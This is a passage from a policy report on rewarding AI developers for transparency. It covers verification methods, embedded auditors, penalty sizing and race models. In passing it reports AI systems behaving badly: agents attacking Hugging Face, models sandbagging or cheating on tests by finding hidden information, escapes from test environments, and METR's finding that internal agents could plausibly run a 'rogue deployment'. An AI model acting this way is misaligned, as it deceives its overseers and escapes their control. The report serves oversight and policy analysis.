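Signing does not protect a company from scrutiny after an accident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. This limit on the reward is sensible, because simpler paperwork in ordinary times does not entitle a company to leniency when something goes wrong.

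Lighter supervision also helps a regulator with few staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If signatories need less attention, its staff can spend more time on other companies.

A company with something to hide might sign to get less attention. Several civil society groups complained in a November open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission could fully examine a few randomly chosen signatories each year, so that signing would reduce routine questions without removing the risk of a thorough inspection.

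A signatory can leave the code at any time, but the FAQ does not describe how the Commission would remove one that broke its commitments. A country copying the arrangement should write a removal procedure in advance, including how soon a removed company would have to prove its compliance another way.

### Medals and public lists

Arbel proposes a "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal", awarded to perhaps three organisations a year at a White House ceremony. Winners would have to publish certain safety practices or tools. He also proposes a public leaderboard showing which developers solve recognised safety problems first. He argues that researchers already compete for citations and benchmark rankings, so public honours could turn some of that competition towards safety and give more influence to the people inside each company who argue for it.

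Three medals a year may be too many. If about six American companies are at the frontier and only they compete, half of them could win every year, and a company might expect to win eventually without doing anything unusual. Opening the award to universities and non-profits would make it harder to win.

Arbel thinks prestige is harder to fake than a tax claim, because a company can't consistently fake the technical work needed to top a leaderboard. But he acknowledges that safety benchmarks can mostly track general capability, and the company with the strongest model would top a leaderboard built on such benchmarks. Judges would do better to reward a published method that other companies had tried and found useful.

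A public list is a weaker honour. The EU has a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, and the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* includes public listing as one of the benefits. The first list named more than 180 organisations. A company may be embarrassed to be missing from such a long list, but the list does not single out the best companies.

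Recognition can also embarrass the government. OpenAI was a signatory of the general-purpose code when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A signature is only a promise to follow some rules, so the attack did limited damage to the Commission. A president who had given the company a safety medal a month earlier would have looked much worse. Officials might also hesitate to investigate a company they had just honoured.

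### Whether older programmes changed anyone's behaviour

Arbel supports his case with two American schemes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the Voluntary Protection Programs, which give approved worksites a flag and a listing on the agency's website. He says injury rates at these sites are about 50% below industry averages. The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, created in 1987, carries no cash prize. He cites an estimate that its benefits were about 820 times its costs, mostly because companies improved their processes while trying to win it.

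The injury figure could be accurate even if the scheme had prevented no injuries. Suppose five worksites have 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6 injuries a year per 100 workers, an average of 4. If the two safest sites join, members' injury rate is 50% below average, although nothing has changed at any site. OSHA's entry rules make this a real concern, because a site generally needs an injury rate no higher than its industry's average to join at the top level.

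Membership may also affect what companies report. A manager who could lose the flag after a bad year has a reason to discourage workers from recording minor injuries. OSHA also exempts members from routine inspections, so even a real improvement may have been motivated by the exemption rather than by prestige.

The Baldrige estimate came from an analysis commissioned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award. Companies that enter a quality competition probably care about quality already, and many might have made the same improvements without the award. But even if 99% of the benefits would have happened anyway, the remaining 1% would be worth about eight times the cost, provided the estimate included all the costs.

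The same calculation shows that the ratio is a poor measure of how much the award changed behaviour. In that case the award would be a good use of public money even if it had caused only a hundredth of the improvement credited to it. A safety medal might also be worth its small cost without making any developer much safer, so neither figure is a reason to choose a medal over a compulsory review.

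Better evidence would come from comparing the same worksites before and after they joined, or comparing new members with similar sites still waiting for approval. There are too few frontier developers for an AI scheme to produce reliable statistics this way. But for a year before the reward begins, a government could at least record what each company publishes, how quickly it reports incidents and how much compute it gives to safety research. If the winners were already doing the same things that year, officials would know they were rewarding existing good behaviour.

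## Checking developers' claims and penalising false ones

A developer that wants a transparency reward has to make claims that the government must verify. It might state how much compute it used, what share went to safety research, how its new model scored in tests, and that it disclosed everything the law asked for. Examiners would need different evidence for each claim. The claim of full disclosure is the hardest to check, because an examiner can't tell from the submitted documents which ones are missing.

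### Evidence for each claim

Claims about compute are the easiest to check because someone has to buy, house and power the chips. If Developer A reports that a training run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the American threshold, examiners can ask for the logs of the software that assigns work to chips. Suppose the logs show 100,000 H100 chips busy for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. At half of top speed, they would have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developer A's figure is right only if the chips averaged 31% of top speed, and its performance records should show whether they did. Invoices and electricity bills can reveal chips missing from the logs.

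The same logs show how much compute went to projects labelled as safety research, but examiners need to check a sample of jobs to see whether the labels are accurate. If 5% of the safety compute went to mislabelled jobs, a random sample of 60 jobs would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, provided each job's chance of selection is proportional to its compute. Without that weighting, the sample could miss one enormous mislabelled run among thousands of small, correctly labelled ones.

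To confirm a test result, examiners repeat the test on the same model. The company can file a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, which changes if anyone alters them. A company, or a model itself, could still hold back during a test. The AI Futures Project thinks examiners could probably detect this if they had enough access to the model and to records of how the company trained it. Scores can also be too high. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by finding hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

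To check whether a company has disclosed every incident, examiners need records that it wrote for some other purpose, such as engineers' fault reports and board papers. If the fault reports describe nine escapes from test environments and the company disclosed four, it has to explain the other five. These records may still omit incidents that staff know about but nobody wrote down.

### Six ways to check, from least to most intrusive

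| Method | What it checks best | State of the method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published material | Research that others can repeat | In use |
| Whistleblowers | Omissions and false figures | In use, though speaking up can be risky |
| Document audits | The reasoning behind a risk report | In use |
| Outside evaluation | Test results | In use, mostly on the company's terms |
| Embedded auditors | How the company uses its compute and what it left out | Pilots and first agreements |
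| Proof from the chips | Amount of compute and where it went | Partly available; the strongest versions do not exist yet |

Anyone can compare a company's published safety policy with its later reports, or run its published code. These checks take little effort, but the company chose what to publish, so outsiders will mostly catch careless mistakes.

Whistleblowers can report what the company left out. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with staff and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the penalties for lying were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors. The argument has some merit because a company can't fake its compute accounts without many people knowing. If ten employees know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. But this assumes they decide independently,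 and fear could silence all ten.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A law could prevent this kind of dispute by naming the officials and evaluators whom staff may contact, regardless of their employment contracts. If developers are rewarded with a tax credit, staff who report false claims could also be paid. The IRS generally pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, which would be $15 million to $30 million if Developer A had to repay $100 million.

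In a document audit, an outsider compares the company's published argument with the internal evidence behind it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered a report that relied heavily on private evidence, including a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR had seen some of that evidence through other projects but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. METR has acknowledged that its early reviews would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

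### METR's report on four companies

In an outside evaluation, the examiner runs its own tests. The most ambitious so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), described earlier, in which companies' lawyers reviewed the answers before METR saw them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

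METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

METR was frank about the weaknesses. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact private details, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It needed good relations with them to do the work.

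These terms were reasonable for a voluntary pilot but would not work if there were a reward. If Developer A could leave without anyone knowing, it would finish the reviews that went well and abandon the others. A government that rewards openness should publish the name of every company that begins a review and withhold the reward from any that drops out.

### Auditors inside the company

An embedded auditor works inside a developer with access like an employee's, so it can look for evidence that the developer didn't think to send. Amodei pledged in September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman soon endorsed the idea. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the same access as senior staff who assess risk, direct contact with the company's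 board, protection from retaliation, and full editorial control. They would let companies redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.

The main dispute was over editorial control. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

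Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. The six-member team has office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

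Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture are off limits. Excluding architecture could affect a compute audit, because the usual formula uses the number of parameters. If Anthropic counts that number as architecture, an auditor would have to calculate compute from chip-hours instead.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs approval to publish. In an OpenAI pilot in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not disclose any redactions.

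Even deep access can produce a report that outsiders can't check. In November, as part of a project separate from the embedded team, METR published an analysis of about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complained that Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow its progress, which readers would need to judge how long the trend could last. An official deciding on a reward should therefore read the unredacted version.

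### Proof from the chips

In principle, a regulator could learn how a company used its chips without sending anyone inside. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes several ways to do this.

One way to check developers' claims is already partly available. The newest AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on their data without showing that data to each other. An examiner could bring a secret test, Developer A could bring its secret model, and both would learn only the score. The board warns that confidential computing would probably not withstand every attack by a government.

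Engineers could also fit existing data centres with tamper-detecting meters that record how much power the chips use and how much data passes between them. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the meters might show that a company was training a model when it claimed to be serving customers, but they could not show what it was training.

Future chips might be able to prove exactly which computation they had performed. The most optimistic experts the board cites think producing such chips at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible to build a version that rival governments could rely on. The board expects any advanced system to take a few years to reach enough of the world's chips. In the meantime, a company could rent computing power in a country that doesn't take part.

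A national scheme doesn't have to wait for proof from the chips. Cloud companies could confirm a developer's reported training run before giving the developer access to their chips, and the regulator can inspect a domestic company's records. Proof from the chips would be most useful between countries that won't admit each other's inspectors.

### Audit duties so far

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks the pledge faces no legal penalty.

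State lawmakers have gone further. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. An annual audit would suit a yearly tax credit better than a checkpoint, since a model might be on sale for months before the audit. California's AB 1405, the auditor register that accompanies SB 813, only helps developers find an auditor.

Senator Warner's bill on early access for the National Security Agency, S.5061, would require developers to hand over a model's weights and all the software needed to run it, according to King & Spalding. That is enough to repeat a test, but not to check how much compute a developer used or what it spent on safety. The bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over test results.

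Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the fullest plan for checking developers' claims. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, separates the question of whether a developer follows its own safety framework from whether that framework is good enough, which auditors often mix. Under the plan, private auditors could eventually help with the first question, but only the government would ever decide the second.

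At first, government examiners would do all the examinations, because there is no healthy market for private AI auditors. Once the regulator certified that a given field, such as biological risk, had enough good auditors, the government and an accredited auditor of the developer's choice would each examine the developer. Later, two private auditors, one assigned by the government, could do most examinations. The government would still do some so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the private auditors.

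A marked difference between two auditors' findings would prompt a review, which gives each auditor a reason to be careful. Developers would also file confidential figures every quarter on how far AI had automated their research, and report any major change within four business days. The blueprint omits the tax credit that the group proposed in 2025, but its examiners could certify a claim for one.

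### How large the penalty has to be

For a company that cares only about money, a false claim is worth making when

*B* > *p* × *F*

where *B* is the benefit it gains, *p* is the chance that examiners catch it, and *F* is everything it loses if they do, including repayment of the benefit.

If Developer A falsely claims a $100 million benefit and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty equals the benefit when the total penalty, *F*, is $500 million. To deter the claim, the government therefore has to take back the $100 million and charge more than $400 million on top. If it only took back the $100 million, the company would still keep $80 million on average.

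| Chance of detection | Total penalty must exceed | Fine on top of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $900 million |
| 20% | $500 million | $400 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 80% | $125 million | $25 million |

Most existing penalties are too small to deter false claims when the chance of detection is 20%. The civil penalty for US tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, so Developer A would lose $175 million plus interest if caught. That deters the claim only if the chance of detection is above 57%. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss from a company that cheats on a public contract. Recovering three times the loss would deter a false claim if the chance of detection were above a third, but the act does not apply to tax claims.

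California's SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Developer A takes in that much in less than half an hour. S.5061 sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, about 1.5% of the daily sales of a model that brings in $200 million a month, though a court could impose more. The EU's maximum fine, $600 million for Developer A, also applies to giving the Commission misleading information, and would be just enough on these figures.

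Better detection reduces the fine the government needs. If examiners check the same claim in three yearly reviews, with a 20% chance of spotting the lie each time, the overall chance of catching it is 49% and the total penalty has to exceed only about $205 million. This works only if the company keeps its records. The US has no time limit on reassessing a fraudulent tax return, so a lie that examiners discover in the sixth year can still be expensive.

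Delay weakens a penalty. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat a $500 million penalty due in four years as if it were about $342 million today, so the government would have to charge about $732 million to match the effect of an immediate $500 million penalty.

Large penalties can also deter honest companies. If Developer A thinks there is a 5% chance that examiners will wrongly call its truthful claim false, a $500 million penalty costs it $25 million on average, a quarter of the reward. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, protect companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith, and never punish a truthful disclosure. The rule on records matters because a company could otherwise destroy the evidence of what it knew. For an honest mistake, a reward scheme could require only repayment with interest.

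The same fine would not deter lying about a checkpoint, because far more money is at stake. If a false test score lets Developer A avoid a six-month stop, the developer gains $1.2 billion in sales. Even if only half of that is profit, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion at a 20% chance of detection, and few regulators would be willing to impose a fine that large.

Losing access to the market is a more natural penalty here. Withdrawing the model for six months takes away what the company gained by lying, and a longer ban punishes it as well. But withdrawal also hurts customers who rely on the model, and a government that uses it every day may hesitate to withdraw it. Excluding Developer A from a $100 million annual reward for three years would cost it $300 million without disrupting anyone else. Exclusion would be the best penalty for false reward claims, with withdrawal reserved for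 models that passed a review on false evidence.

### Free speech and trade secrets

American companies can challenge a disclosure law as forced speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought these parts probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. Courts are more lenient about laws that require companies to report plain facts about their own products. A duty to report compute, test scores and the dates of incidents should therefore be easier to defend in court than a duty to say how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

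A reward has an advantage here because a company can turn it down, but there are still limits on the conditions the government can attach. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the federal government could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt its position on prostitution. By the same logic, the government could require Developer A to publish its research on monitoring AI systems in order to receive a credit for it, but probably could not require the company to endorse the government's views on AI.

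Trade secrets raise a similar problem. In 2002, another appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because publication would have destroyed the value of the secret recipes without compensation. The Supreme Court had been more sympathetic to disclosure in a 1984 case about pesticide data. A company that submits data to get a licence, knowing that the agency may reveal it, generally can't claim compensation afterwards. But if the government promises secrecy and then publishes the data, it may have to pay.

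The law should therefore state in advance which material will become public and which will stay with examiners. ARI would keep the quarterly filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. It would require public summaries only of the parts about safety, testing and oversight, which are less commercially sensitive.

### Whether the examiners are up to it

Very few people can do this work. METR's chief executive told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of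 resident examiners. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. Six people can check a few important claims well, so a scheme should specify which claims the money depends on.

Developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. This would protect trade secrets, but each company would need its own team from the same small pool of evaluators.

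Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator with inside access to several frontier developers would be a much more attractive target, so the government should inspect its security before accrediting it.

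Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture itself but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already had a joint business group. The evaluators' open letter would rule out an examiner that has other significant business with the company it examines.

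METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluation groups share board members, staff and donors with one another, have close ties to AI companies, and grew with money from effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, once advised OpenAI on policy. Such overlaps are a good reason to use examiners from several backgrounds, though they don't show that any finding was wrong, and the field is so small that most experts have worked for a developer.

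ARI would have developers pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pass the money on to auditors. It would also rotate auditors, restrict moves between auditors and developers, and cap the share of an auditor's income that could come from any one company. The cap can't be very low, because an auditor with five clients, all frontier developers, must get at least 20% of its income from one of them.

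An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this kind of arrangement. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors with factories that were assigned auditors at random. The assigned auditors were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. They reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Checking a smokestack is much simpler than checking an AI developer, but in both cases auditors are tempted to please a client who pays them.

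The IRS can confirm that Developer A paid $50 million for computing power, but its staff are poorly placed to judge whether an experiment tested a safety method or made a model more capable. CAISI's examiners could make that judgement. However, US tax returns are confidential even within government, so Congress would have to let the IRS share Developer A's claim with CAISI. Otherwise Developer A could describe a project as safety research to one agency and as ordinary product development to the other without either noticing.

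## How developers, rivals and other countries would respond

A company deciding whether to join a transparency scheme compares the reward with what it has to give up. If it joins, its rivals, including foreign developers, can use what it publishes and win customers while it waits for a review. If the scheme's designer ignores these responses, the government may reward companies for information that was already public, or slow down only the companies that obey.

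### Who joins first

As with publishing a single piece of research, joining a scheme pays off only if the reward and any goodwill cover the compliance cost and the profit lost to rivals. Suppose Developer A can claim a $100 million credit, compliance costs $10 million, and goodwill is worth nothing. It breaks even if disclosure costs it $90 million in profit, or 0.45% of its $20 billion revenue. If it makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, joining would lose it money only if rivals took more than $300 million of its sales, or 1.5%. Publishing a monitoring method is unlikely to cost it that much, but publishing a new training method easily could.

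Companies that already publish most of their work will join first, since they can get the credit by disclosing little more than they do now. Companies whose advantage comes from chips or a large customer base, rather than secret methods, should follow. A leader with a valuable secret will join last, if at all. This is an example of adverse selection, in which a single price attracts the sellers with the least to offer.

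A leading developer's reluctance to disclose can be expensive to overcome. Suppose three developers can each earn a $100 million transparency credit by spending $10 million on compliance. Disclosure would also cost an open-weight developer $5 million in profit, a follower $60 million and the leader $400 million. The open-weight developer and the follower join, and the government pays $200 million. To attract the leader as well, the government would have to offer all three more than $410 million each, spending over $1 billion extra for one more company's disclosures. It could spend less by paying separately for the leader's most useful methods and requiring whatever examiners need at the checkpoint.

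Rivals' disclosures give Developer A a reason to join only if they are restricted to members, because it can read public disclosures without joining. If access to rivals' incident reports were worth $50 million a year to Developer A, it would join even if disclosure cost it up to $140 million in profit.

### When silence is a bad sign

A reward for transparency can be small when customers already press developers to disclose. Suppose five developers have models with different danger ratings, from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), and customers know a rating only if the developer proves it. Each point of suspected danger costs a developer $50 million in business. If all five stay silent, customers assume an average rating of 3, so the safest developer gains $100 million by proving its rating. Customers then assume that the silent developers average 3.5, so the one rated 2 gains $75 million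 by proving its rating too. This continues until only the most dangerous developer is silent, and customers can infer that its rating is 5.

Now suppose disclosure also costs each company $60 million in lost secrets. The companies rated 1 and 2 still disclose, but the one rated 3 would gain only $50 million from disclosing, so it stays silent along with the two more dangerous companies. Customers can no longer tell a mediocre company that is protecting its secrets from a reckless one. A $20 million reward would be enough to get the company rated 3 to disclose. If customers ignored safety, the reward would have to be at least $60 million.

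A company may stay silent for other innocent reasons, such as making a loss and so having no use for a nonrefundable tax credit, or never having run a test and so having no result to show. Meta's absence from the EU code does not by itself show that its models are less safe. Because US tax returns are confidential, customers wouldn't know who had claimed a credit unless the government published a list. The list should also name ineligible companies, so that customers don't mistake them for companies that refused.

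### Staying below a threshold

A company that plans to train slightly above a compute threshold can often stop just below it and lose little performance. In Jensen's model, discussed below, a system's performance grows as a power of the compute used to improve it. If performance grows with the square root of compute, using 5% less compute lowers performance by only about 2.5%.

A company has more reason to cut a training run short to avoid a review if it expects to fail. Suppose failing would lead to a six-month stop, costing Developer A $1.2 billion in sales. Its expected loss is $60 million if it sees a 5% chance of failing and $600 million if it sees a 50% chance. Companies with the most doubts about their own models will therefore be the most willing to cut a run short, and those are the models examiners most need to see.

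Developers would gain less by stopping just below a threshold if their duties increased in steps. For example, a developer might have to register its plan at half the threshold, conduct a short test at three quarters, and undergo a full review at the threshold. Examiners could then ask why a registered run had ended early.

Developers could also split a training run among affiliates. Suppose a law used the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but copied the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Developer A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and passes it through three affiliates, each of which adds 2.9 × 10²⁵, just under a third of the original amount. The final model has used 1.77 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but every company has stayed below the threshold that applies to it. The law could prevent this by counting all the training behind a set of weights, whoever did it. That count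 would still not combine two separately trained models that a company sells as one product, so examiners should test the product as customers will use it.

If the trigger is a test score, a company might train its model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project suggests giving the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability. It also suggests having AI systems search the company's research for signs that the company trained the model to underperform, and keeping some tests private so that companies can't prepare for them.

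A company could get around limits on how it divides its compute by using the compute reserved for customers to produce training data. It could have an outside firm generate the data with its model, count this as customer use, and then take the data back. It could also train on records of what customers did with the model. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. If Developer A had to reserve 70% of its compute, or $7 billion, for customers and a tenth of that was really research, it would gain $700 million of research compute. That is more than the $500 million the project's proposed limits would leave it for capability research.

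The simplest way for a developer to avoid a review before release is to keep its best model in-house. It could sell an older model and submit the best one for review only when a successor was nearly ready. A scheme with a checkpoint at release therefore also needs one before internal use.

### Small developers and followers

Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If complying costs $10 million, a 25% credit covers the cost only for a developer that spends at least $40 million on qualifying research. Developer A spends $400 million. A start-up that spends $20 million would receive $5 million and lose $5 million by joining, even if its research was excellent. A shorter application or a minimum payment would help smaller developers.

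Exempting small companies from compulsory duties protects them at first, but they face a cost when they grow. At California's $500 million revenue line, $10 million is 2% of revenue, compared with 0.05% for Developer A. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that critics such as the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fist and colleagues make a similar concern a test for any policy, and would avoid rules that systematically disadvantage more cautious developers or that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

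Publication gives followers methods that the leader paid to develop. This is good for safety if a follower copies a way of monitoring its models. It may also narrow the leader's advantage, and economic models give conflicting results on whether a closer race is more dangerous. An exchange open only to members could instead shut out newcomers, so any developer that meets its security and disclosure rules should be able to join.

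Joint review dates, such as the 30 June submission date in *Rolling Thresholds*, stop companies from gaining by rushing their tests. They also make it easier for companies to agree not to compete. If two developers would each spend $112 million on a larger training run just to keep up with the other, both save money by agreeing to skip it. That could make the industry safer, but customers lose a better product, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the companies held back out of caution or to avoid the effort of competing.

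An agreement between competitors to hold back products can break antitrust law, whatever the motive. Having the regulator set the date and receive each submission separately is safer, because companies then have no reason to discuss their plans. *Rolling Thresholds* would also let competitors examine each other's models for faults. Independent examiners could do this without giving each company an early look at what its rivals were about to sell.

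### Why helping the careful developer can backfire

A subsidy for a somewhat more careful developer can reduce safety, as Jensen found. In the model, written with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

*performance* = *B* × (*performance compute*)^*β*

*safety* = *A* × (*safety compute*)^*α* × *performance*^(−*θ*)

Here *B* and *A* measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and *β* and *α* measure how well each scales with compute. The last term, *θ*, is the strength of the trade-off. When it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Safety is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance that it does not. A company's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

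The first result is about the price of compute, so it applies to a compute tax. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a price cut leads companies to quadruple both kinds of compute, performance doubles. Safety falls by 29% if *θ* is 1.5, but rises by 41% if *θ* is 0.5. For identical companies, a higher price improves safety only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. A tax on all compute could therefore make the industry less safe if the trade-off is weak, because companies would cut safety work too. There is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

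Which company it is better to subsidise depends on what "careful" means. If the careful company is the one that thinks a disaster would be worse, subsidising its rival is often better. In one example, the careful company considered a disaster twice as bad as its rival did, and the subsidy halved the recipient's compute price. Subsidising the rival produced more safety at every strength of trade-off tested.

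Subsidizing compute for the more careful of two companies can increase the overall danger, because the less careful company is more sensitive to competition. It cuts safety precautions to keep up, and the careful company may be unable to make up for the added danger. If the less careful company gets the subsidy instead, its comfortable lead lets it do more for safety, and the careful company cuts its own precautions less than its rival would have.

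If "careful" instead means believing that safety is hard to achieve, the usual intuition is more reliable. Subsidising the careful company is better when the two companies' beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If every company can cause one, this result no longer holds. A huge subsidy to any single company can make a disaster very unlikely by leaving its rivals unable to compete, but this creates a monopoly.

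The model assumes that companies choose once, at the same time, knowing everything about each other, and that none can enter or leave the market. The researchers tested their claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them. They studied cheaper compute that companies could use for any purpose, and a credit that pays only for extra safety research should be less likely to backfire. They suggest studying contracts in which a company commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute, which would be closer to the rewards discussed here.

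### When knowing a rival's progress raises risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

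Teams also differ in enmity, *e*, which is how much they mind losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is high, skill matters more than taking risks.

When everyone knows everyone's ability, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

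*safety* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Had its lead been 0.9, the chance would have been 10%. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is cannot react in this way. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
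|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but companies that test their own models cannot realistically choose it. Their practical choice is between the last two columns, and which of them is safer depends on the rivalry. Publishing everyone's ability raises the risk from 33% to 42% between two bitter rivals for whom skill matters most, but lowers it from 56% to 42% between two milder rivals for whom risk-taking matters more.

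In the model, nobody enforces a minimum level of safety. If examiners refused to let any team win with a safety level below 0.8, the chance of disaster could not exceed 20% in any of these races. The teams learn about one another's ability but not one another's safety methods, so the result is a reason to send details of a company's latest progress to the regulator, but not to keep safety research secret. Jensen also reports later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

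### When companies can respond to one another

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to hold each other to an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading AI model gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits. The companies can agree to match the pace of safety knowledge, with each threatening to race if the other speeds up.

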